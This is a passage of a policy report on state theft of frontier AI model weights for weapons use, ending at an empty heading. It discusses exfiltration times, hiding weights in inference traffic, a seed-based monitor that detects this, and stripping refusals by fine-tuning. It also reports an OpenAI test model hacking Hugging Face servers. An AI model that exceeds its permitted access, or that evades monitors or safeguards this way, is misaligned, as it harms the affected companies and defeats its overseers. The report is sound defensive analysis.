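# North Korea, Iran and the Theft of AI Model Weights for Biological and Chemical Weapons

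## The argument and the terms it uses

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, usually keep the weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without going through the company. One harm that security researchers consider is that the thief would use the model to help make biological or chemical weapons.

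One argument about AI model weights is that a state with skilled hackers and a weak biological weapons program would gain more from a stolen frontier model than any other attacker able to steal one. According to this argument, such states are the main reason to protect model weights against state theft. North Korea is the main example, and Iran is a lesser one.

### What the weights give to whoever holds them

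A language model turns a user's text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations using its weights, and turns the result back into text. Training, which sets the weights, accounts for most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. Both models are several generations old, but the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running a model explains why the weights are worth stealing. RAND listed only two other things a thief would need: computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the calculations), which the thief might work out from the weights.

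*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen research secret, such as a training method, is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas a stolen weight file can be used immediately. Weights are therefore more useful to steal for a country with a small AI industry.

Most people use frontier models through hosted access, meaning that they send requests to the maker's computers and get answers back. The maker has trained the model to refuse some requests. Separate filters screen what goes in and out, and the maker monitors accounts and can close them. The filters and monitoring run on the maker's computers, so a copy of the model on somebody else's computer lacks them. The copy still has the refusals, because training put them into the weights, but the holder can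 train it a little further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND report, said that the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model had already shown how poorly trained-in guardrails hold up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that users can strip many safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

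The loss is also permanent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a developer hosting a model can update the filters, withdraw a user's access, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to copies that others hold. Zhang is writing about weights that a developer publishes, but the same applies to weights stolen by exfiltration, the copying of data out of a network without permission. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, plans separately for deployment measures, which target misuse by customers, and security controls, which target theft of the weights. The deployment measures do not restrict a thief who runs a stolen copy.

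Nevo said that how long a stolen model stays useful depends on what the thief wants it for. A country that wants the best model for its economy will find its copy overtaken within months. Someone who wants to do one terrible thing needs only a model that is good enough for that thing, and it will stay good enough however far the company advances afterwards. This is true, but if open-weight models catch up with the stolen one, the thief has gained only a head start.

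### Uplift, expertise and weak programs

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than without it. The counterfactual is what the actor could achieve without that model, whether through open-weight models, hosted access, scientific literature or foreign help. A model may be very capable in microbiology and still give no uplift to an actor who already has a good microbiologist or can download an equally capable model.

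How much a stolen model would add therefore depends on the baseline, and people choose different ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, suggests comparing a team that has the model with a team in a world where the best AI dates from 2023. That comparison is a sensible way to assess how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, but it is the wrong one for theft, because North Korea in 2026 can download models far better than those of 2023. The baseline for theft has to be everything the state could get this year without stealing. Zhang notes that shared baselines of this kind are often difficult to establish.

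Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not fully convey. In laboratory work, it includes noticing that something has gone wrong and knowing what to try next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats it as one of the main barriers that remain for non-experts once AI has made information easy to get. Much of the dispute over uplift is about how much tacit knowledge a model can supply.

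In this report, a weak program is a suspected weapons program with some staff, laboratories and state backing but no demonstrated ability to make reliable, deliverable weapons. Its staff have training, so they are not novices, but they lack something they need. AI companies have considered a similar category. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". According to Zhang, in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, would help such programs with weapons of mass destruction, though this is not the same as finding that it would.

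The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological and toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have. Pharmaceutical-based agents, which matter in Iran's case, are medical drugs, such as sedatives or opioids, that someone has adapted to incapacitate or kill.

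### How RAND grades attackers and defences

Planning a defence against a state's hackers requires a specific measure of their ability. RAND's 2024 report defines five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the tier of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use both scales. The tiers' figures for people, time and money are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

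| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
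| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

An OC4 operation has more money and staff than an OC3 operation, and it can also draw on state resources that a gang lacks, such as legal cover for its staff and the ability to intercept communications. RAND's experts scored 38 ways of attacking a developer and judged eight of them infeasible for everyone up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. In this report, "state-grade protection" means protection at SL4 or SL5.

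The tiers grade operations rather than countries, so the same state may run low-budget criminal campaigns at OC3 and a few more serious operations at higher tiers. Nevo described OC4 as the limit of what most countries can manage but routine for a handful, which RAND credits with more than a hundred such operations a year. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, while for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim the same. RAND also warns that its feasibility scores describe a single attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying has better odds than the scores suggest.

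Researchers see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and know them well, but they are less confident about the higher tiers. Experts gave Nevo very different views of those tiers. Some thought ordinary industry practice would keep out any state, while others thought no physically possible defence would. Nevo rejected the first view as contrary to the record and thought the second somewhat overstated, but the range between them is still wide.

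### Two axes

In this argument, possible thieves differ in how able they are to steal a well-guarded file and in how much weapons expertise they lack. Expertise matters because a model that supplies it is most valuable to those who lack it.

Terrorist groups lack specialists, but according to RAND even the well-resourced ones reach only OC3. Advanced weapons states (Russia and China are the usual examples) can steal the weights, but the argument assumes that they already employ the specialists whom a model would imitate. North Korea, and perhaps Iran, have both a serious shortage of specialists and a strong ability to steal the weights.

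Whether a group can steal a model's weights depends on how well they are protected. If a developer protects its weights only to SL2, a capable criminal gang can take them, and perhaps a terrorist group or someone who buys from the gang can get them too. North Korea stands out only once protection reaches about SL3. The argument is therefore about whether it is worth paying to go from SL3 to SL4 or beyond, and has little bearing on whether a developer should invest in security at all.

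*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes stopping at security good enough to hold off well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders, and calls protection against superpowers implausible. It treats public release as the greater danger because terrorists could then use the model, and it considers them far likelier than superpowers to make biological weapons. The argument about North Korea concerns a state between these two categories, one that is better at hacking than any terrorist group but falls well short of a superpower.

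Anthropic's policy comes closer to the argument. For models that help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. It recommends stronger precautions when a model could replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities, could develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Such a model would likely need security around SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible governance regime. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. It names no country, and it concerns novel weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, while a weak program might want help with something much less ambitious.

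The second axis is less secure than the first. It assumes that uplift grows as expertise shrinks, but Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether dangerous AI capabilities mainly help people who already have expertise or mainly enable novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers, while experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed and breadth. This pattern would support the argument, since the staff of a weak program would be among those who gain most. But it is a conjecture about individual users, and a weapons program is an organisation, which can fail for reasons that help from a model would not fix.

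### Five conditions

Spelled out for a single state, the argument is a chain:

1. The state can steal the weights.
2. It can run the model once it has them.
3. It has a weapons program that added expertise would improve.
4. It could not get the same help elsewhere.
5. It wants the weapons that would result.

The argument fails for a state if any one of these does not hold. A state with excellent hackers does not pose this danger if its government has no interest in biological weapons, and a government that badly wants them gains nothing by stealing a model if a free one would work as well.

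An argument that needs several conditions to all be true is weaker than it feels. If each of five conditions has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8^5). If each has a 50 percent chance, it is about 3 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the conditions are not independent. A government that wants biological weapons is more likely to have a program, and more likely to assign its best hackers to the theft. Each probability should therefore be estimated as if the earlier conditions were true, or the product will be wrong, probably too low. Even a small probability may still justify a large expense if the harm is great enough.

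Some of the conditions are matters of degree. A state might run the model slowly, on too few chips, or have a program that expertise would improve only a little. The fourth condition also changes over time, and neither North Korea nor Iran controls that change, because every new open-weight release raises the baseline.

Even if all five held for North Korea, they would show only that its theft of a model is a reason for state-grade protection. Calling it the main reason requires comparing North Korea with other thieves, and Chan and colleagues complicate that comparison. They write that states with high baseline capabilities may receive less relative uplift, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories.

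## What a thief needs to copy and run a frontier model

The size of a weight file determines how long a thief needs to copy it and how much hardware the thief needs to run the model. Both requirements are the same for North Korea as for anyone else, and simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of them.

### The size of the file

The size of a model's weight file is roughly the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly train with two bytes per parameter. They often run the finished model with one byte or half a byte, which makes the file much smaller and the model slightly less accurate.

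The leading American companies do not publish parameter counts for their closed frontier models, so this section uses large open-weight models as a guide to their size. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2, released that July by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has about one trillion. The last row of the table is a hypothetical larger model.

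| Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 TB | 0.67 TB | 0.34 TB |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 5 trillion (hypothetical) | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2.5 TB |

One terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, is a convenient round figure for the size of a model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure in its example. A closed model could be several times larger, which would increase copying time and memory in proportion.

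### Getting it out of the building

A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so the transfer time is eight trillion divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second.

| Speed of the outgoing copy | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Many homes have a one-gigabit connection, so bandwidth alone will not stop a thief. A thief would use the slower speeds to avoid notice, or because the developer limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression makes weights easier to steal, so the real times could be shorter than these.

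Limiting outgoing data helps because it slows the copying, which gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 2 percent chance each day of spotting the intruder. Their overall chance would be about 17 percent over nine days and about 85 percent over 93 days. The 2 percent is invented, and the real chance would depend on how the thief behaved, but time has a large effect at any plausible figure.

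The machines that answer customers are harder to protect because they have to send data out all day. Rinberg and colleagues note that this traffic often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day. An intruder who controlled one of these machines could try to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, and filters that look for strange text catch only clumsy attempts.

Their defence relies on how a language model chooses its words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one using random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer, with small differences because chips round arithmetic slightly differently from run to run. A hidden message, however, would require tokens that the seed does not explain.

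In the proposed system, a server between the model and its customers logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the logged answers and flags tokens that were too unlikely given the seed. Security staff then investigate large discrepancies. The thief can send data quickly and risk detection, or hide it within the small variation that normal rounding produces, which takes far longer.

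Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the amount of information a thief could smuggle out by more than 99.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The models in the tests were far smaller than a frontier model. The guarantee also assumes that the intruder cannot tamper with the logs or the checking server and cannot predict which answers the server will rerun. It does not cover theft of the physical machines or an upload through a developer's laptop, which matters because a state that can place an insider or steal an employee's credentials does not have to send the weights out through customer traffic. The paper presents the method as a way of moving from SL3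 towards SL4, the same step that the argument about North Korea is meant to justify. Even if the method works at full scale, it protects against only one route of theft, and the others need their own measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that proposes hardware-enforced protection for weights, describes securing them against the top tier of attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

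Rinberg and colleagues point out that a copy that takes months or years to complete may no longer be valuable. By Nevo's reasoning, this matters less to a weapons program, which needs only a model good enough for its task. But the operation would be pointless if a free model of equal ability appeared during those 200 days.

### Running the copy

The chips that run large models, called accelerators, have their own fast memory, which must hold the whole weight file and working space for each conversation if the model is to run at normal speed. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 gigabytes. A server usually has eight, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for a 1 TB model with 128 gigabytes to spare. At half a byte per parameter, the same trillion-parameter model would fit on four. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the 1 TB file would need 13 of them for the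 weights alone, which in practice means two servers of eight.

The number of users determines how many such servers a thief needs. Suppose that 50 weapons researchers each ask the model 100 questions a day, and that each answer takes 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. The model must then produce 50 million tokens a day, or about 1,700 a second if all the work falls within eight hours. An eight-accelerator server shared by many users can plausibly produce one or two thousand tokens a second, so one or two servers would be enough. Agents that work on a task for hours without human input would use more tokens, but a weapons program could add servers one at a time. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, which a favoured institute could get even in a country with chronic power shortages.

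A public service would need far more hardware. If 100 million people each asked ten questions of the same length a day, the service would have to produce 10 trillion tokens a day, 200,000 times as many as the weapons program. At 2,000 tokens a second per server, it would need about 58,000 servers, or more than 450,000 accelerators. Large services use their chips more efficiently than this, but even with a tenfold improvement, the service would need tens of thousands of accelerators.

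Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. That seems right, and it applies even more strongly to North Korea. But the argument rules out only the commercial use of a stolen model. A small group of scientists with priority access to their government's chips may have enough to run the model for their own work.

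A state with no modern accelerators might still be able to run a stolen model on ordinary servers. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, so at one byte per parameter a computer has to read about 32 gigabytes from memory for every token. A server with a terabyte or more of ordinary memory, reading 400 gigabytes a second, could produce at most about 12 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token answer would take around 14 minutes. One patient researcher could tolerate that wait, but the server would be far too slow for 50 people at once. Ten such servers could serve ten people. This approach depends on the stolen model having a similar design, which its maker may not have disclosed.

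### Software and engineers

The thief needs the model's architecture as well as its weights. RAND suggests that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights, which is plausible because a weight file normally records the name and dimensions of each block of numbers. The thief also needs the table that converts text into tokens, a small file that developers often store near the weights. If the developer keeps the weights encrypted, the copy is useless without the key.

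Free programs such as vLLM and Ollama run open-weight models, and engineers could adapt one to run a closed model. The difficulty would depend on how much the closed model's design differs from published ones. A model with an unusual internal layout could take a good team weeks or months to get working, and small mistakes might leave it running but noticeably less capable. Adapting the software would still take far fewer people than building a frontier model.

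North Korea probably has engineers who could run a stolen frontier model. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes new AI research units, including Research Center 227 of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence agency. The government is reportedly setting them up near universities that train its hackers and programmers. The article also describes North Korean IT workers who seek remote jobs at foreign AI companies under false identities, partly for the training. About 20 other companies showed interest in one of these workers for AI development roles on the day the worker interviewed with an AI-focused organisation. During the interview, the worker fed the questions to a language model and read out the answers, which is better evidence of persistence than of skill. Iran has a larger and more open university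 system, with strong computer science departments, so it should find a few suitable engineers more easily.

### Chips and rented computing

Public evidence about North Korea's AI hardware is thin and points to modest equipment. Patrick reports in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* that the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean state think tank, found North Korean researchers using Nvidia graphics cards that US rules prohibit anyone from exporting to the country. The researchers studied facial recognition, speech and the tracking of several moving objects, and tried to improve accuracy and speed on limited computers. Patrick calls the card the GeForce RTX 2700, probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018.

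An RTX 2070 has eight gigabytes of memory, so holding a 1 TB model would take 125 of them. Linking that many gaming cards into one usable machine would be very difficult, and a frontier model would run slowly on it at best. North Korea may have better hardware that this finding misses, since the finding comes from published research and a military or intelligence unit would have no reason to advertise its chips. The cards do show that banned Nvidia hardware reaches the country. The South Korean institute also says cooperation with China and Russia could speed up North Korea's practical use of AI, and either country could easily supply a few servers.

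Less is publicly known about Iran's advanced chips. Ukrainian investigators who took apart Iranian-designed Shahed drones found many components from American companies, so Iran can get sanctioned electronics in large numbers. But those parts are small and cheap, whereas an eight-accelerator server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and is easier to trace.

Neither North Korea nor Iran can expect to buy advanced AI chips legally. Under the US export rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials refuse by default any request to re-export H200-class chips to countries under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists both among those countries. They may still be able to smuggle chips in. Johnson mentions reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to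 China. If export controls do not reliably stop shipments on anything like that scale, they are unlikely to stop every shipment of eight or sixteen chips.

A thief could also rent computers abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that until November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to chips, even when shipping the same chips would have required a licence. Separate US sanctions already prohibited American companies from serving North Korea or Iran, but a customer can lie about who it is. 38 North reports that North Korean operators have opened and kept fraudulent accounts on platforms that check their customers' identities. At an assumed $3 per accelerator per hour, renting eight accelerators for a year would cost about $210,000. The thief would risk exposure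 by putting a stolen file and a secret weapons project on someone else's computers.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The main concern was Chinese AI companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, issued the rule under the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country.

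North Korean and Iranian companies fall under the rule, but "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed used in US export law. In its January rule, BIS put the H200 below 21,000 units, so a customer would need more than 570 of them to cross the threshold. An eight-chip server has less than 1.5 percent of that amount. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train a large model abroad, but does almost nothing to stop someone from quietly running a finished one. The licences it now requires for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries with a high risk of diversion may do a little more to hinder smuggling.

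Hardware is therefore an obstacle for a small weapons team, but probably not a decisive one. A government that had stolen a frontier model could very likely find eight accelerators or accept slow answers.

### Whether anyone has done it

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. No theft of closed frontier weights appears to have been confirmed since. The known leaks came from people the developer had trusted with a copy. Someone with access to Meta's first Llama model posted it online in 2023, and in 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models.

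In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had disclosed that the incident affected internal datasets and service credentials, according to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*. The incident was not weight theft, but it reflects badly on security at both companies because credentials can give access to weights.

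Distillation, which some American officials and security experts also call theft, means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. It copies some of the model's behaviour through hosted access, without taking the weights. Just Security, an American law and policy publication, describes disclosures in February 2026 of industrial-scale Chinese distillation. Distillation would suit North Korea badly, because training the imitating model takes many more chips than running a stolen one.

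The lack of publicly reported thefts is only weak evidence that weights are safe. A careful thief would try to leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might have commercial or legal reasons not to disclose it. But no attempt by North Korea or Iran to steal a weight file is publicly known either, so any estimate of their chances has to be based on what their hackers have achieved against other targets.

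## North Korea's record of digital theft

North Korea has stolen more money by computer than any other government, and those thefts are the main reason to think its hackers could steal a model's weights. But stealing money differs from copying a terabyte of data out of a company, so the country's less famous thefts of documents and designs are a better guide to whether it could steal weights.

### The units and their names

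*The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), is the fullest public account of these hackers. MSMT is a group of 11 governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, that tracks how North Korea evades UN sanctions. Much of the report rests on these governments' unpublished intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, though security companies supplied some of the data. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korean hacking.

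The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, commands the country's most capable hackers. MSMT counts at least seven distinct groups in the bureau. Security companies each use their own names for these groups, so one group may have four or five. The loosest name is "Lazarus", which journalists and companies have used for almost any North Korean hacker. MSMT uses it only for four groups under a unit called the 110 Research Institute.

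TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, steals cryptocurrency. It took about $2.58 billion between January 2024 and September 2025, roughly nine-tenths of the cryptocurrency theft that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributed to North Korea in that period. Kimsuky, which belongs to another unit, spies on officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers, mostly by tricking them into giving access to their files and correspondence. Andariel steals technical data from defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations to help the country's weapons programs.

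The most successful thieves therefore work on raising money while others steal weapons information, though this division is probably not rigid. MSMT reports that North Korean hackers increasingly share methods and goals, and one of its member governments believes that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, can probably give orders directly to operational units when an operation is important enough. Kim could presumably assign TraderTraitor to steal a model, but he would lose whatever money the group would otherwise have brought in.

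### How much they have taken

Most of the stolen money is cryptocurrency, digital money whose owners authorise payments with a secret number called a private key. A public ledger records every payment, so investigators can work out fairly accurately how much was stolen, though working out who stole it is harder.

Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the best-known annual totals for North Korean cryptocurrency theft. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports the company's totals for 2023 and 2024, and Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025) reports its total for 2025. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) includes the US State Department's total for 2025.

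| Year | Chainalysis | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $660.5 million | About $0.8 billion (implied by MSMT's growth rate) |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | At least $1.19 billion (MSMT) |
| 2025 | At least $2.02 billion | More than $2 billion (US State Department) |

MSMT counts only thefts that its members can attribute to North Korea with high confidence, so its figure for 2024 is a minimum. MSMT's total rose by about half from 2023 to 2024, while Chainalysis's doubled.

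The full-year total for 2026 is not yet known, but it will be several times larger. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) lists nearly $300 million stolen from the company KelpDAO in April, more than $387 million from the exchange Bitget, and more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October. Those three thefts total about $7 billion. The FBI attributed the KelpDAO and Binance thefts to North Korea, and Bitget itself blamed North Korea for the theft it suffered. Chainalysis attributes almost 90 percent of this year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks to North Korea.

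A few large thefts account for most of these totals. MSMT lists 31 thefts for 2024, three of which brought in 70 percent of the money, while the median theft was worth only $5 million. It lists nine for the first nine months of 2025, one of which brought in 89 percent of the money. Chainalysis also found fewer attacks with higher payouts, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*.

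### Bangladesh Bank, Bybit and Binance

North Korean hackers stole from banks before they turned to cryptocurrency. According to a criminal complaint that US prosecutors published in 2018, the hackers were sending deceptive emails to employees of Bangladesh's central bank about a year before they took any money. In February 2016 they used the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network that carries payment orders between banks, to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's account. They also disabled the printer that would have shown the Bangladeshi bank's staff what was happening. The New York Fed stopped most of the orders, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, where much of it was laundered through casinos.

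The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, was much quicker. Bybit kept its reserves in a wallet that required several employees to approve any transfer, and it managed the approvals with software from a supplier called Safe{Wallet}. According to MSMT, TraderTraitor hackers probably posed as recruiters in early February 2025 and sent a Safe{Wallet} developer a malicious file disguised as a job test. They used the developer's access to change what the software displayed. On 21 February, Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but actually gave the hackers control of a wallet holding nearly $1.5 billion. Requiring several approvals did not prevent the theft because every approver saw the same false screen.

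Binance has published a report on the October 2026 theft. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) (the figure is in Singapore dollars) and Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) summarise it. In June an engineer on the team that maintains Binance's wallets searched for a programming tool and downloaded a version that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords. By then the hackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer's colleagues were.

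In September a different engineer, who was looking for a new job, received a message on a recruitment platform from someone posing as a project director. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a fake company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.

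They waited another nine days. On 29 October they began moving money. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then went on to others. Binance received an alert about the large transfers and tried to stop them, but the last one went through nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent. North Korea denies responsibility.

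Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the Binance theft, the largest so far, was the use of Binance's AI tool, and that the other techniques were classic and needed no AI model. The record supports this, since fake recruiters had already featured in the Bybit theft and in many before it. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that other experts suspect the hackers also used their own AI to choose targets and deceive staff, but that nobody has confirmed it.

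### Suppliers and software packages

Like Bybit, the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost money through another company. In 2024 a TraderTraitor hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn deceived an employee of Ginco, which provided the exchange's wallet software. A few months later the group used the access this gave them to alter DMM Bitcoin's payment requests and took about $308 million. DMM Bitcoin closed as a result. MSMT also counts the theft of about $235 million from the Indian exchange WazirX as an attack through a supplier, although investigators have not settled exactly how it worked.

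MSMT traces these methods to a 2023 attack on 3CX, a company that makes telephone software for businesses. The hackers entered 3CX through another company's financial trading application, which had been tampered with, and then reached the systems 3CX used to build its own programs. 3CX then sent its customers software that contained a backdoor.

Hackers can reach even more victims through free software packages, because programmers build their own programs on top of thousands of them and rarely inspect each update. MSMT describes a group called CryptoCore uploading dozens of malicious packages to a public library for JavaScript programmers, mostly as bait for fake job tests. In March 2026 North Korean hackers took over the account of the main maintainer of Axios, a package with roughly 100 million downloads a week, and published two malicious versions, which stayed up for about three hours.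 Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, which Microsoft identified as Sapphire Sleet, its name for CryptoCore.

OpenAI disclosed in April that an automated process it used to sign its Mac applications had downloaded and run a poisoned version of Axios. It found no evidence that anyone had reached user data or altered its software, and it replaced the signing certificate as a precaution. The hackers targeted Axios users broadly and probably did not have OpenAI in mind. Still, their code ran inside OpenAI's build systems. No other publicly known North Korean operation has come as close to a frontier developer, though this one was still far from reaching the model weights.

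Other hackers can also compromise widely used software packages. In March 2026, somebody compromised LiteLLM, a package that programmers use to connect their software to language models. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* attributes that attack to a group called TeamPCP, not to North Korea, and puts the package's downloads at 95 million a month.

### Workers under false identities

North Korea also has teams of programmers, working abroad or at home, take remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. MSMT found teams in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China alone. Most are meant to earn wages for the state, but some steal from their employers.

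North Korean IT workers have stolen much less than the country's specialist hackers. In MSMT's list for 2024, they carried out nine of the 31 thefts but took only about $23 million, or 2 percent of the total. Their largest attempt was against Munchables, an online game. Developers inside the project, who were probably North Korean, took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million in March 2024 and returned it the next day. They had not worked out how to move so much money off its network, where the fast routes accepted only tiny amounts and the official one imposed a 14-day wait. Getting the stolen data out would also be a large part of the difficulty in stealing model weights, even for an insider with plenty of access.

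US prosecutors announced in June 2025 that some of these workers had used stolen American identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, including a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used access gained through the contractor job to open technical files covered by US arms-export controls. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean for its internal AI team after four video interviews. The new employee's computer began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4 cut it off within half an hour.

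No North Korean worker appears to be publicly known to have been hired by a frontier AI developer or a major chip designer, but the workers are applying to companies that do business with them. Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models, said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that they increasingly sought AI and machine-learning jobs. High pay would explain that interest without any plan to steal a model. But a worker hired for the salary would already be inside the company if the government later wanted something other than money.

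### Thefts of data in bulk

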